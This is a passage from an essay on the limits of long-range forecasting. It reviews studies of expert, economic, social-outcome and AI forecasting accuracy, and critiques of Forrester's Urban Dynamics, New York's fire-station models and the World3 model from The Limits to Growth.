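However, each of these forecasts is a single number, which may make the record look worse than it is. An economist who sees a 30% chance of recession will still publish a positive growth figure, because growth is more likely. We would need her probabilities to know whether she recognized the risk.

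Surveys that ask for probabilities have also had failures. In October 2022, economists in a Wall Street Journal survey put the chance of a US recession in the next 12 months at 63% on average. No recession came, so the average forecast had a Brier score of about 0.40. In April 2019, the International Monetary Fund made the opposite mistake, which it could not have avoided. It forecast world growth of 3.6% for 2020, but output fell by about 3% because of a pandemic that began after the forecast.

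Economists do somewhat better when they only estimate how uncertain the distant future is. *An Empirical Evaluation of Some Long-Horizon Macroeconomic Forecasts* (Lunsford and West, 2023) used historical data from many countries to test forecasts up to 50 years ahead, each with a range that should contain the outcome 68% of the time. For growth in output per person, growth in productivity and inflation, several models produced ranges that contained the outcome close to 68% of the time in the median country, although the figure varied considerably between countries. For interest rates, most of the ranges were too narrow.

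Makridakis and Taleb argued that people underestimate how wrong their forecasts can be. The interest-rate results support this, and the growth results suggest that a simple statistical model can sometimes avoid the mistake. But the test at 50 years is weak, because even 150 years of data contain only three non-overlapping periods of that length.

Social scientists have had less practice at forecasting. *Insights into the accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change* (Grossmann et al., 2023) reports the results of a large tournament that tested them over just one year. In the first round, 86 teams received past data on subjects such as life satisfaction, political polarization and racial bias in the United States, and forecast each month of the following year. On average, their forecasts were no more accurate than the combined guesses of 802 members of the public, or than simple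 rules such as "no change", the historical average or a straight trend line.

Some teams did better than others, particularly those that had studied the subject they were forecasting and used simpler models. The tournament began in 2020, early in the Covid pandemic, which may have made the year unusually hard to predict. Even so, these attitudes usually change slowly. That alone did not give the experts an advantage, because slow change also makes "no change" a more accurate forecast. To beat that forecast, an expert has to know something about when and why attitudes will change.

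### Does one rate of decline fit?

| Subject | Horizon | Baseline | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politics and economics, *Expert Political Judgment* | 1–2 years, then mostly 3–5 | Equal probabilities: 0% of variation explained | Experts explained about 16%, then 13% |
| New nuclear powers | 25 years | No change: 0.12 | Experts 0.05, non-experts 0.08 |
| Border changes | 25 years | No change: 0.23 | Experts and non-experts 0.15 |
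| Dates of new technologies, Fye and colleagues | Up to 10 years, then 11 or more | No convincing one | 38–39% correct, then 14% |
| Mixed long-range forecasts, Mullins | 10 to more than 20 years | Uninformed guess | Better than a guess, with no difference by horizon |
| PredictionBook questions | Under 1 year, then over 5 | Always 50%: 0.25 | 0.162, then 0.140 |
| Metaculus questions | Under 1 year, then longer | Always 50%: 0.25 | 0.151, then 0.167–0.169 |
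| Recessions | 9 to 20 months | Never predict one: 0 of 153 | 5 of 153 predicted |
| Growth in output per person | Up to 50 years | Range should hold 68% of the time | About 68% in the median country |
| Social attitudes | Up to 1 year | No change, average or trend | No better on average |

No single rate of decline fits these results. Economists miss most recessions a year ahead, while a few experts on nuclear weapons made forecasts that were still useful 25 years ahead. How quickly social forecasts appear to get worse depends heavily on which questions the researcher asks and how she scores them, whereas the doubling time of a small error in a weather forecast depends mainly on the atmosphere. A claim that forecasts become worthless after five years, or that they hold up for 25, therefore means little without a stated subject and baseline. These results also cover only state forecasts,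 so they don't show how quickly forecasts of an action's effects get worse.

Even within one subject, it is risky to extend the measured decline. Tetlock and colleagues fitted a curve to their scores at 5, 10 and 25 years:

Brier score after t years = 1 ÷ (1 + (t/α)^(−β))

Here α is the number of years after which the score reaches 0.5, and β sets how sharply the score rises. Someone who always gives a probability of 50% scores 0.25. The curve for borders reaches that score just after 50 years, while the curve for nuclear experts stays below it for at least a century.

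Three horizons from one period of history are very little evidence for a claim about the next century. The formula also lets the score rise to 1, although a forecaster who knows nothing can always get 0.25. Beating 0.25 is easy when events are rare. If 12% of the remaining candidate countries acquired nuclear weapons every 25 years, about 22% would have them after 50 years, and a forecaster who knew only that figure and gave it for every country would score 0.17.

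## Whether more data or better forecasters would remove the limit

A forecast can fail because the forecaster used a poor model or lacked information that someone could have collected. It can also fail because nothing anyone could have known beforehand determined the outcome. Better data would help in the first case but not in the second, where a planner would do better to spend the money on flexibility. A bad score doesn't show which kind of failure occurred, so researchers have had to find other ways to distinguish them.

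### Skill and luck

Martin, Hofman and colleagues (2016), in *Exploring limits to prediction in complex social systems*, divide the causes of success into skill and luck. For a book, skill means every stable quality that affects sales, including how good the book is and how well known its author is. Luck is everything else:

success = f(skill) + luck

Here f gives the success to expect at each level of skill. Books with exactly equal skill will still sell in different numbers, and that variation is luck:

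luck share = average variance among cases of equal skill ÷ variance among all cases

Martin and colleagues measure accuracy by R², which is 1 minus the ratio of the forecaster's squared error to that of someone who always predicts the average. Zero means no better than the average, and 1 means perfect. (For yes-or-no events, this is the Brier skill score with the event's frequency as the baseline.) An ideal forecaster would know every book's skill and the function f, so all her errors would come from luck:

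best possible R² = 1 − luck share

If luck accounts for 30% of the variance in outcomes, no forecaster can explain more than the remaining 70%. A forecaster who explains 50% has shown that luck accounts for at most half. Luck's share could be much smaller, because another forecaster might explain more.

Martin and colleagues applied this to Twitter by trying to predict how many times people would share a link. They had 852 million posts from February 2015, and trained their models on the first three weeks and tested them on the last. Models that used facts about the content had an R² below 0.05. Facts about the person posting were much more useful, and the best model reached 0.48. How often people had shared that person's earlier posts predicted almost as well alone as all the facts together.

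They concluded that much of the remaining variation was probably luck. But extra facts may also fail to help because they all leave out the same factor, such as which celebrities happened to be online that morning.

A simulated network of 7 million users made it possible to measure luck directly. Each user who received a link passed it on with a certain probability. The same link could be started from the same user 1,000 times, and any difference between runs had to be luck. When all links were equally infectious, a forecaster who knew everything about the start could reach an R² of about 0.93. When infectiousness typically varied by 15% from link to link, the highest possible R² fell to 0.60, even though the forecaster still knew each link's infectiousness exactly. This is probably because more variation produces more highly infectious links, whose spread is harder to predict.

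In another test, the forecaster had only an estimate of how infectious a link was. As the typical error in that estimate rose from 20% to 30%, the best R² fell from 0.8 to below 0.6. The exact figures depend on a very simplified model of how people share links, but they suggest that small errors in estimating infectiousness can make forecasts much less accurate.

These forecasts were all made before the event, but many of the more impressive claims about predicting success involve what Martin and colleagues call "peeking", watching the first stage and then predicting the rest. A film's opening weekend is a good guide to its total earnings, but by then the studio can't choose a different script. London's flood planners also peek when they check the rate of sea-level rise every five years. This helps because they have yet to build most of the new defences, but it would not help with a decision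 they had to make all at once.

### The same songs in different worlds

Nobody can restart a real society 1,000 times, but in 2006 Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts did something similar on a small scale. More than 14,000 people visited their website, Music Lab, where they could listen to 48 songs by little-known bands and download the ones they liked. Some visitors saw only the names of the songs and bands. The website assigned the others at random to one of eight "worlds", where they could also see how often earlier visitors to that world had downloaded each song. Every world began with the same songs and no downloads.

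Different songs became hits in different worlds. "Lockdown", by the band 52metro, ranked 26th among visitors who could not see the download counts. Among those who could, it came first in one world and 40th in another. Quality, as measured by what people chose without seeing the counts, still mattered. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but the others could end up almost anywhere.

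In a second version of the experiment, the website listed the songs in order of popularity, and success became even harder to predict. The share of success due to luck therefore depends on how easily people can see and copy each other's choices, which could change a great deal in forty years.

People presumably think harder about buying a house than about downloading a free song, but they also look at what other buyers are doing. The depositors in Merton's invented bank run copied each other when their savings were at stake.

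### Predicting children's lives

Family income and school performance often persist for years, which might make a child's life easier to predict than a hit song. *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) describes a competition that tested this, the Fragile Families Challenge. Researchers received 12,942 pieces of information about each of 4,242 American families, collected between a child's birth and ninth birthday. They had to predict six outcomes at age 15, including the child's grades and whether the family had been evicted.

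None of the 160 teams that submitted valid predictions did well. The best R² was about 0.2 for grades and for material hardship, such as being unable to pay bills, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. A simple model was only slightly worse. Its four variables were the mother's race or ethnicity, education and marital status at the child's birth, and the same outcome, or something close to it, at age nine. Unlike real forecasters, the teams had the advantage of training their models on the age-15 results of half the families.

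Those six outcomes might have been unusually hard to predict. *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds of Outcomes* (Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) extended the test to 484 outcomes, with up to 15,160 models trained for each. The median R² was 0.03. For the typical outcome, the selected model improved on a single-variable model by only 0.01.

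A few outcomes were much easier to predict. R² was 0.63 for whether the child's main caregiver was married to the other parent, 0.62 for the child's height and 0.53 for household income. These outcomes mostly change slowly, and the Moderate Meliorists would expect such outcomes to be easier to predict. But a simple model that used only a child's sex and height at nine predicted height at 15 about as well as the best model.

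### What the data missed

For *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks* (2024), Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues interviewed 40 of the families to find out why the grade predictions had failed. They deliberately included many children who had done much better or worse than the winning algorithm predicted.

Some of the apparent causes happened after age nine, so no one could have recorded them then. One girl's father died, her mother became depressed, and the girl began to struggle at school. A boy with a predicted grade average of 3.15, on a scale from 1 to 4, got 1.75. He attended an online school, and that term he had moved his schoolwork from the dining room to the basement, where he often played video games.

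Other causes were already there at age nine, but the survey missed them or measured them badly. It missed an elderly neighbor who had been getting one girl ready for school every morning. Another girl had said she was "not very close" to her mother, which was the lowest answer available and did not show that they physically fought.

People can usually find a reason for a surprising result once they know it, so the interviews are better evidence of what kinds of causes the data missed than of how much each mattered. The interviews didn't reveal a short list of extra questions that would have greatly improved the predictions.

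Lundberg and colleagues split the squared error into two parts:

expected error = variation among children with identical records + error in estimating the average for those records

Data on more children can reduce only the second part. More facts about each child can reduce the first part but may increase the second, because fewer children will share the same record. Even a model limited to 1,000 facts and every pair of them would have 500,500 quantities to estimate, and the teams had 2,121 children to learn from.

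### A test with millions of people

*Births are difficult to predict even with rich survey and full-population register data* (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, 2026) reports a competition with far more cases. In it, 147 researchers tried to predict which Dutch residents aged 18 to 45 would have a child within three years. They used a survey in which only 1,382 people had known outcomes. In a second phase, 12 teams used government records on about 6 million people.

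| Data used by the best model | Share of new parents it identified | Share of its "yes" predictions that were right |
|---|---|---|
| Government records | 64% | 55% |
| Survey | 66% | 91% |

The higher birth rate in the survey sample made the survey model look better, but that model also had the smaller error when Sivak and colleagues tested both models on the same people. Much of its advantage came from asking people whether they intended to have a child, which the government records did not include. Adding people to the government data made little difference beyond about 100,000, so knowing people's intentions was more useful than having millions of extra cases.

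Sivak and colleagues also estimated how much of the error was luck. They simulated people whose intentions never changed, so the only uncertainty came from conception, pregnancy and failed contraception. They scored the predictions by F1, which combines the two percentages in the table and equals 1 for a perfect forecast. They estimated that the highest possible score for the survey was between 0.86 and 0.94, depending on how many births resulted from failed contraception. The best real model scored 0.76. Better information might close part of the gap, but some of it is probably other kinds of luck, since real couples separate or change their minds.

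In *On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction*, Yan and Rahal (2024) object to claims that any outcome is inherently unpredictable. What looks like luck to one researcher may be predictable to another with better data. The helpful neighbor, for example, would count as luck only until information about her was added to the model as a useful predictor. Nobody can know how accurate predictions could become, because nobody can tell when researchers have found the last useful fact.

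This is a good objection, but it means nobody can promise that the missing facts will turn up. A planner needs to know what anyone could have found out by the day of the decision. The father's death may have had causes that already existed when his daughter was nine, but no realistic survey would have detected them. Similarly, an outcome in a chaotic system can be fully determined and still impossible to forecast.

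### When luck cancels out

City planners rarely need to predict one child's grades or one couple's plans. Of the people in the Dutch records, 15% had a child within three years. Among 10,000 such people, we would expect 1,500 new parents. If each person's outcome were independent of the others', the typical error in that number would be about 36, which is √(10,000 × 0.15 × 0.85). A planner could therefore predict the number of new parents quite well without knowing who they would be.

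The average effect of an action can also be estimated when individual outcomes can't be predicted. For example, a trial can estimate how much tutoring raises average grades even if nobody can predict a particular pupil's grades.

Averaging does not help when the same luck affects everyone. If a recession lowered each person's chance of having a child from 15% to 12%, a forecast of 1,500 new parents among 10,000 people would be 300 too high. Averaging also doesn't help much when people copy each other, because early luck then spreads to those who come later, as it did in Music Lab. The failures to predict individual lives are therefore weak evidence against forecasting a city's averages. Recessions and wars are a bigger problem, and several could happen in forty years.

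### What AI forecasters change

AI systems have quickly become better at forecasting over weeks and months. Lu (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters*, gave 12 language models questions from the Metaculus website about the second half of 2024, along with summaries of the news. On average, the answers became known 38 days later. OpenAI's o3 model had a Brier score of 0.135, better than the 0.188 of its older GPT-4o. This supports Yan and Rahal, because some of GPT-4o's error might have looked like luck until o3 did better with the same news. A group of expert forecasters still did better than the AI models, but Lu extended the trend in a straight line and estimated that AI would match them before May 2027.

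Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, tested more recent models on 1,499 questions about the last months of 2025. They work for FutureSearch, a company that builds AI forecasting tools. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.134, OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 0.149, and Gemini 2.5 Flash, an older and smaller Google model, scored 0.179. About 29% of the events happened, so assigning every event that probability would have scored about 0.21. Gemini 3 Pro's skill score against this baseline is about 0.35. AI agents wrote the questions and decided the answers, and an expert who checked 100 of the answers found four errors.

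Newer models have appeared since, so these scores probably understate what AI can do now. But the answer to every question in this test was known within about ten weeks of the research for the forecasts. Beating every human forecaster over ten weeks would not show that an AI system could forecast decades ahead, because many of the causes of an event ten weeks away are already in the news. If a court is due to rule in December, for example, the judges may already have heard the arguments by October, which would make the ruling easier to predict.

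The best possible score also falls as the horizon gets longer, and it falls faster for some subjects than for others. Imagine two quantities that differ from town to town, such as average age and average income. Each year, independent shocks add variance equal to 1% of today's variance in age and 10% of today's variance in income. (The percentages are invented.) If v is that yearly fraction, a forecaster who knows today's figures exactly, but can't foresee the shocks, can reach at most

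best R² after t years = 1 ÷ (1 + vt)

After one year, the limits are 0.99 for age and 0.91 for income, so both look very predictable. After 25 years, the limits fall to 0.80 for age and 0.29 for income. A more intelligent forecaster could do better on income only by foreseeing some of the shocks. If those include inventions nobody has yet made, Popper's argument applies to an AI system as much as to a person.

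Researchers can't easily test AI on long-range questions from the past. A current model asked to forecast the year 2000 as if it were 1975 has already been trained on texts that describe what happened. Researchers could train a model only on texts written before 1975, but it would have much less training data, and they would still have only one history to score it against. They could also seal AI forecasts today, but they couldn't score the 25-year ones until 2051.

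## Computer models of cities and of the world economy

Some computer models of society are more than fifty years old, so researchers can already compare their long-range results with what happened. In 1969 the MIT engineer Jay Forrester published *Urban Dynamics*, a book about a simulated city. He used the simulation mainly for effect forecasts, such as what would happen if a city built cheap homes or knocked them down. Three years later, some of his colleagues used the same method to simulate the whole world. Their model is best known for scenarios in which population and industry collapse during this century.

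### Inside Forrester's city

Frazier's *An Answer From the Computer* (1971) describes how Forrester worked with John Collins, a former mayor of Boston whose office was next to his. They simulated a typical American city, not a real one, and divided it into nine stocks.

| | Newest or best paid | Middle | Oldest or worst paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business | New enterprise (12 years) | Mature business (20 years) | Declining industry (30 years) |
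| Housing | Premium housing (30 years) | Worker housing (50 years) | Underemployed housing (50 years) |
| People | Managers and professionals | Skilled and semi-skilled workers | Underemployed people |

The numbers are average life-spans, so 12 years means that about one in twelve new enterprises becomes a mature business each year. As they age, businesses employ fewer people and homes pass to poorer residents. The city has a fixed area of land, so once it is full, nothing can be built until something is demolished.

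People move in or out depending on how the city compares with everywhere else. The model calculates how many underemployed people arrive by multiplying a normal arrival rate by an attractiveness multiplier. Bartelet's *Analysis of the boundaries and a possible extension* describes this multiplier as the product of five factors: the chance of moving up into skilled work, the supply of housing, the tax money spent per person, the number of jobs, and whether the city has a program to build low-cost homes. A factor of 1 leaves migration at its normal rate. Because the model multiplies the factors, a shortage of jobs can cancel an improvement in housing.

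In a simplified example with invented numbers, a city has 100,000 underemployed people and 80,000 jobs for them. Arrivals equal departures when the multiplier is 1. The jobs factor is proportional to the number of jobs per person. The city then builds enough cheap homes to keep the housing factor at 1.2.

| | People | Jobs | Jobs per person | Housing factor × jobs factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the program | 100,000 | 80,000 | 0.80 | 1.0 × 1.0 = 1 |
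| Just after it starts | 100,000 | 80,000 | 0.80 | 1.2 × 1.0 = 1.2 |
| After people have moved in | 120,000 | 80,000 | 0.67 | 1.2 × 0.83 = 1 |
| If the homes also displace 8,000 jobs | 108,000 | 72,000 | 0.67 | 1.2 × 0.83 = 1 |

People keep arriving until worse job prospects offset the benefit of better housing. Job prospects end up equally bad whether or not the new homes take land from business, but the city has fewer jobs in total if they do. In Forrester's model, outsiders take about 20 years to catch up with a change in the city's attractiveness, so a program can look successful for a long time before most of the newcomers arrive.

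Demolition has the opposite effect. If the city knocks down homes until the housing factor falls to 0.8, people leave until there is one job per person. With 80,000 jobs, 20,000 people leave. If new firms on the cleared land add 10,000 jobs, only 10,000 people leave.

### Growth, stagnation and four failed programs

Forrester ran the full model for 250 years. For about the first hundred, jobs, homes and population grow together. Then the land fills up and construction falls sharply. The existing buildings keep aging, leaving the city with fewer jobs and more cheap housing, which attracts more poor people. Eventually some of the slums decay so badly that they are worth replacing, and the city revives for a while. These cycles get smaller until the city settles into permanent stagnation, with few new businesses and many underemployed residents.

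Forrester then simulated four kinds of help for the stagnant city, each over 50 years. A free and completely effective training program turned 5% of the underemployed into skilled workers every year, but newcomers replaced almost all of them. Financial aid from outside raised the number of underemployed people by 8% and the number per available job by 9%. A program that created jobs also attracted so many people that it achieved little. Building low-cost homes had the worst results because the homes took land from new businesses and attracted more people. The program was meant to house 5% of the underemployed each year but housed only half that many because land and labor ran short.

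Forrester recommended removing 5% of the cheapest housing each year and encouraging new businesses to use the land. In his model this led to more businesses, lower taxes and fewer underemployed people for each job.

### Numbers set by judgment

In *Modelling complexity*, Batty and Torrens (2001) note that Forrester based his model's relationships on casual knowledge and observation, and checked only that the results resembled a typical American inner city. A review for the Society of Actuaries (1971) also noted how much depended on judgment. In Reason's *The Limits of "Urban Dynamics"*, the engineer William Patterson liked the general approach but objected that Forrester called his work preliminary and then cited it as the authority for his conclusions.

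According to Patterson, Forrester replied that a system's behavior depends much more on how its parts are connected than on the exact numbers. *Low Income Housing in the Context of Jay Forrester's Urban Dynamics* (Jarzynka 2006), a master's essay by a student who admitted to a bias in favor of public housing, tested this claim by changing the model. Forrester had assumed that a large housing program could by itself triple the rate at which poor people moved in, on top of the effect of the additional homes. When Jarzynka removed this assumption, fewer poor people came, but the curves kept their shapes. Jarzynka also allowed some old homes to become more valuable, as they do when a poor district becomes fashionable, and the city still stagnated.

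Changing a connection made more difference. Forrester's cheapest class of housing includes derelict buildings, so his stagnant city seems to have more cheap homes than its poor residents need. Jarzynka put the derelict buildings into a separate stock. The 250-year run barely changed, except that the poor now faced a housing shortage and fewer of them came. But when she cleared 5% of the slums each year, most of the benefit Forrester had found disappeared. Her program removed only derelict buildings, while his also removed habitable homes. Much of that benefit may therefore have come from driving poor people away, although her program probably also freed less land.

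Forrester was right that many of the exact numbers in his model had little effect on the overall pattern. But two versions of the model can produce nearly the same 250-year history and still give different forecasts of what demolition would achieve, so a realistic history is weak evidence for its forecasts of what a policy would do.

Van Gameren and van der Hee (1978) concluded that only 42 of the model's 118 variables determine how it behaves, and that growth depends mainly on the city's attractiveness and on people's movement between classes. A good study of why poor people move to cities would therefore have tested the model better than more accurate figures for most of its other equations.

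### The world outside the city

John Kain, a Harvard professor, thought Forrester overstated how much housing attracts migrants. Jarzynka cites some evidence for his view from research on chains of moves, in which a family moves into a new home, another family takes its old one, and so on. The cheapest homes, at the end of the chain, were more likely to go to people who already lived in the city, and newcomers tended to have higher incomes. She also found that every program that built housing in the model, for any income group, still increased unemployment.

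People also move to cities that have no homes for them. Manila's slum population grew from about 30,000 in 1946 to 6.3 million in 2020, or roughly half the population. In Forrester's model, a severe housing shortage would have kept most of them away, but many migrants to such cities build their own homes and find informal work. Bartelet concludes that the model could not reproduce the history of these cities with any starting conditions and parameters. Bartelet bases this conclusion on the model's structure and the growth of real cities, not on new simulations, but it is a serious problem for a model that Forrester presented as covering processes common to all urban areas.

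Forrester's model also assumes that the rest of the country stays the same, which may be reasonable when one city acts alone but not when a national government pays for homes everywhere. If every city becomes 20% more attractive, poor people have no new reason to move to any one of them. The simplified city would then keep both its better housing and its 0.8 jobs per person, unless the homes displaced some of the jobs. And if every city demolished its cheapest homes, the people who lost them would have nowhere to go. The four programs are therefore weak evidence about national policy, although both critics and supporters judged it by them.

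Critics also complained that the model had no suburbs. It couldn't represent a resident who commutes to a job five miles outside the city boundary, or a manager who works downtown and lives outside the city.

Detroit tests Forrester's advice more directly. It built much less public housing than most large cities, cleared slums, and set aside large areas for industry near good transport. By the 1990s it had about 60,000 empty lots. The carmakers had moved to places with cheaper labor, and other businesses did not take over the land. Jarzynka found that the model could produce a city like Detroit if managers and skilled workers were much less willing to live near poor people than Forrester had assumed. She counted this in the model's favor, but this is weak support because she chose the change after she knew the outcome. Detroit is better evidence against the idea that cleared land alone brings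 jobs.

A model built with real data also produced different results from Forrester's on jobs. *An Examination of Four Housing Policies for New York City* (Rider, 1972) started from Forrester's work and added the city's figures on housing stock, rents, running costs and returns on capital. In this model, restricting new construction and demolishing more slums drove the poor out of the city, as Forrester had found, but these policies had little effect on the number of jobs or on upward mobility.

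### What counts as success

In the simplified city, demolition raises the number of jobs per person from 0.8 to 1 because 20,000 people can no longer find a home and leave. Demolition is a success by that measure, even though the city still has 80,000 jobs. Cheap housing lowers the ratio, but the 20,000 people it attracts presumably come because they expect to be better off there.

Harvey Garn and Robert Wilson in 1970, and the physicist Leo Kadanoff in 1971, similarly objected that the ranking of the programs depends on what one wants for a city and for whom. Gregory Ingram complained that Forrester never stated his criteria. Jaeckel (1972), in *Forrester's Urban Dynamics*, examined the model's assumptions, varying the rates at which businesses and homes age, the competition for land and the ratio of underemployed people to jobs. He held that a model's predictions deserve only as much trust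 as the assumptions that determine them.

A better measure of success can change what people conclude from a forecast, but it doesn't make the forecast more accurate. Even if Forrester was right about every effect of demolition, a mayor who cared about the people it displaced could reasonably reject his advice.

### What happened in Lowell

The US Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) gave Forrester's group $210,000 in the early 1970s to test the model over two years. Louis Alfeld, who ran the work at MIT, recalls in *Urban Dynamics—The First Fifty Years* (1995) that HUD's advisory committee included some of the model's harshest critics and would not accept a relationship without published data or research to support it. The researchers asked the committee to suggest alternatives to test. HUD replied that a weak hypothesis doesn't become acceptable because nobody has offered a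 better one. HUD was right, but its position meant that the two sides never agreed on a test.

Meanwhile, the group worked with Lowell, a former mill town in Massachusetts with 12% unemployment. The model implied that Lowell should save land for employers. After students had used an empty factory for a year, a company offered it to the school board at a bargain price. The board refused because it wanted the site to provide jobs. Six months later Wang, a computer company, bought the building and brought 1,000 jobs.

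Alfeld is sure that the model helped Lowell, but admits that nobody could separate its influence from everything else that affected the town. The group had adjusted some parameters until the model matched Lowell's past growth, but had only census figures and a few newspaper stories to check whether the model got the town's housing and employment right. Wang's arrival was also partly luck, and the company went bankrupt in 1992.

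The group had a clearer result in Concord, a small town near Boston whose residents wanted to stop it growing. Simple models suggested that limiting new homes would work but would make houses very expensive. The town bought up land and restricted its utility network. Between 1970 and 1990, its population grew only from 15,000 to 16,500, while the price of a typical three-bedroom house rose from $42,500 to more than $300,000. Hayek called this kind of forecast a pattern prediction, but any economist could have made it without a computer, and house prices rose in many other towns too.

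Few researchers tried to test the model after HUD rejected it. In 35 years of the field's main journal, Bartelet found only two papers that evaluated its results, and thought neither was thorough. There is therefore too little evidence to say that the whole model failed. However, it fits fast-growing cities badly, which counts against the claim that it fits all cities, and Rider's model and the case of Detroit count against the claim that demolition brings jobs. Nobody has properly tested whether cheap housing leaves a city's poor with worse job prospects. To do so, researchers would need to compare many similar cities that built different amounts of it for reasons unrelated to their economic future.

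### Lee's requiem

Other models besides Forrester's had the same problem. During the 1960s, American planning agencies built large models to forecast where people would live, work and travel. In "Requiem for Large-Scale Models" (1973), the planner Douglass Lee listed seven faults in these models and argued that they had achieved none of their goals.

| Fault | What it means |
|---|---|
| Hypercomprehensiveness | The model tries to copy too much at once and serve too many purposes |
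| Grossness | Its results are too coarse for the decisions people have to make |
| Hungriness | It needs enormous amounts of data |
| Wrongheadedness | Its equations do not behave as its builders think they do |
| Complicatedness | It has too many interactions for anyone to follow |
| Mechanicalness | The way the computer calculates affects the answers |
| Expensiveness | It costs more than it is worth |

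Lee recommended starting with a particular policy problem and building the simplest model that would help. *Urban Modeling Traditions* (O'Neill, Rahmanadad and colleagues) reports that after such criticism many of the large models were left to universities, while planners relied on narrower forecasts of travel and population. Interest revived in the late 1990s, after data and computers had improved.

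Those improvements help with the data and the cost, and they let critics run a model themselves, which HUD's committee could not do in the early 1970s. They do less to correct wrongheadedness, and they may make complicatedness worse, because a faster computer makes it easier to add equations.

### New York's fire stations

The fire models built by the New York City-RAND Institute came closer to what Lee recommended. The city and RAND set up the institute in 1969, when fires and false alarms were rising quickly and money was short. Its analysts had a specific problem, deciding where to put fire companies, and they used local data. One of their tools was a simple rule for how far the nearest company has to travel:

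average distance = constant × √(area ÷ number of available companies)

For example, if a district closes 4 of its 25 companies, the average distance rises by about 9%, since √(25/21) is 1.09. But if 10 companies are usually out fighting fires, closing 4 cuts the number available from 15 to 11, and the distance rises by about 17%. The true rise would be larger still, because the remaining companies would each have more fires to fight.

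In November 1972, New York closed six fire companies and moved seven others, and it cut more during the financial crisis of 1975. Large parts of the South Bronx burned during the decade. In *A Plague on Your Houses* (1998), Deborah and Rodrick Wallace blame the cuts for much of the destruction and for the disease and homelessness that followed. The journalist Joe Flood argues in *The Fires* (2010) that some of the calculations ignored traffic and assumed that companies were always at their stations, when in the Bronx they were often out. He also describes officials sparing stations in politically influential districts.

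Defenders point out that fires were increasing well before 1972, and that landlords were abandoning buildings and sometimes burning them for the insurance. They also argue that politicians, not analysts, decided how much to cut. All of this could be true even if the closures made the fires worse. To measure the effect, researchers would have to compare districts that lost a fire company with similar districts that did not, which is difficult because officials did not choose the districts at random.

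The models estimated how quickly firefighters would arrive, but not how much more would burn or whether people would leave a neighborhood after several bad fires, which the city also needed to know. A simple model with good local data can forecast how far firefighters must travel and still leave out the effects that matter most.

### Why city models are hard to validate

Batty and Torrens argue that models of complex systems can rarely follow either of two traditional rules for a good model. One is that a model should explain as much as possible with as few assumptions as possible, and the other is that it should pass a test on data not used to build it.

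Many city models divide the land into plots, each either developed or not. With 10,000 plots, there are 2^10,000 possible cities, a number with more than 3,000 digits. Many different sets of rules could lead to the one city that exists, so a model that matches it may still have the wrong rules.

The best check of a city model would be to use it unchanged in a second city, but researchers usually change the model to suit the new place, so a good fit there is weak evidence for the original. One project tried to apply the same group of models to several cities, but incompatible data and software made its results inconclusive. A modeler could instead fit a model to half of a city and test it on the other half, but there is little reason to expect a model of the center to work in the suburbs.

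Some modelers respond that they aim to improve debate, not to predict. This is reasonable, and the discussions in Concord seem to have achieved it. But a model can help people discuss demolition without providing evidence that demolition works.

### World3 and its scenarios

The most famous system dynamics model is World3, which Donella Meadows, Dennis Meadows and their colleagues at MIT built for the Club of Rome, a group of scientists, officials and business leaders. The model simulates the world's population, industry, food, pollution and non-renewable resources from 1900 to 2100. The team's book, *The Limits to Growth* (1972), describes the results.

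In the standard run, which assumes no major change in how people behave, industry grows until resources become hard to obtain. World3 sets the share of industrial capital needed to obtain them at 5% until 40% of the resources are gone. The share rises to 10% when 50% are gone, 20% when 60% are gone and 50% when 70% are gone. This leaves less capital for other production, and machines wear out faster than industry replaces them. Farms can no longer get enough fertilizer and equipment, so food production falls and death rates rise. Population peaks after industry does and then falls during this century.

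Doubling the resources does not prevent collapse, because industry then grows until pollution damages farming and health. The runs that avoid collapse combine better technology with deliberate limits on the growth of population and industry.

*The Limits to Growth* describes its model's results as predictions "only in the most limited sense of the word", because they show general patterns and not values for particular years. But it also concludes that if growth continued unchanged, the world would reach its limits within a hundred years, and a sudden decline would probably follow. This is a conditional state forecast with a deadline of 2072. It is hard to prove wrong, because if no collapse comes, defenders can say that people changed course.

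Critics often accuse the book of having predicted that oil would run out in the 1990s. It did not, but it did publish a table showing how long known reserves would last. If a stock would last s years at today's rate of use, and use grows at a rate r each year, it lasts

ln(1 + rs) ÷ r years

For oil, the book used s = 31 and r = 0.039, which gives 20 years, or 50 years with five times the reserves. The table was based on known reserves, and the book predicted that people would find more.

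A more serious criticism is that small changes can remove the collapse. In 1973 researchers at the University of Sussex argued that the collapse could be postponed indefinitely if technology kept improving by a percent or two a year in areas such as recycling, pollution control and farming. In 1976 Vermeulen and de Jongh reported that changing three parameters by 10% from 1975 onward prevented the fall in population. *The Limits to Growth* warned against relying on steady improvement in every area. Both sides made assumptions about future technology that the data of 1972 could not settle.

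### Fifty years of comparisons

In a 2008 paper, the Australian scientist Graham Turner compared the scenarios with data from 1970 to 2000. He found that the world had followed the standard run more closely than the runs with advanced technology or deliberate limits on growth. Gaya Herrington repeated the exercise in 2021 with newer data and a later version of the model. The best fits were now the scenario with doubled resources, which leads to a steep collapse, and the one with rapid technological progress, in which growth stops and some quantities decline but there is no comparable collapse.

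Nebel and colleagues (2023) adjusted World3's parameters until its output matched the data as closely as possible. The new version still shows overshoot and collapse, with most peaks higher and a few years later. This answers the complaint that the old parameters were out of date. But because they used the data to choose the parameters, the close match is not an independent test of the model.

None of these comparisons is strong evidence for a collapse, because most of the data come from a period in which growth continued in all the scenarios. In the standard run, the world begins with enough resources for 250 years at the 1970 rate of use. If use grew by 4% a year, they would last 60 years, and twice the resources would last 76 years. A chart of resource use would look the same in both cases for the first 60 years, and it would look no different if people were about to discover a substitute.

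Simple baselines do well over such periods too. World population was about 3.7 billion in 1970 and was growing by about 75 million a year. Adding 75 million every year gives 5.95 billion for 2000, within 4% of the actual figure. If a model of the whole world economy matches population up to 2000, that is therefore only weak evidence for the model.

Suppose someone thinks collapse and continued growth are equally likely. If a model that ends in collapse had an 80% chance of matching the data so far, and one without collapse had a 70% chance, the match should raise her probability of collapse only from 50% to 53%.

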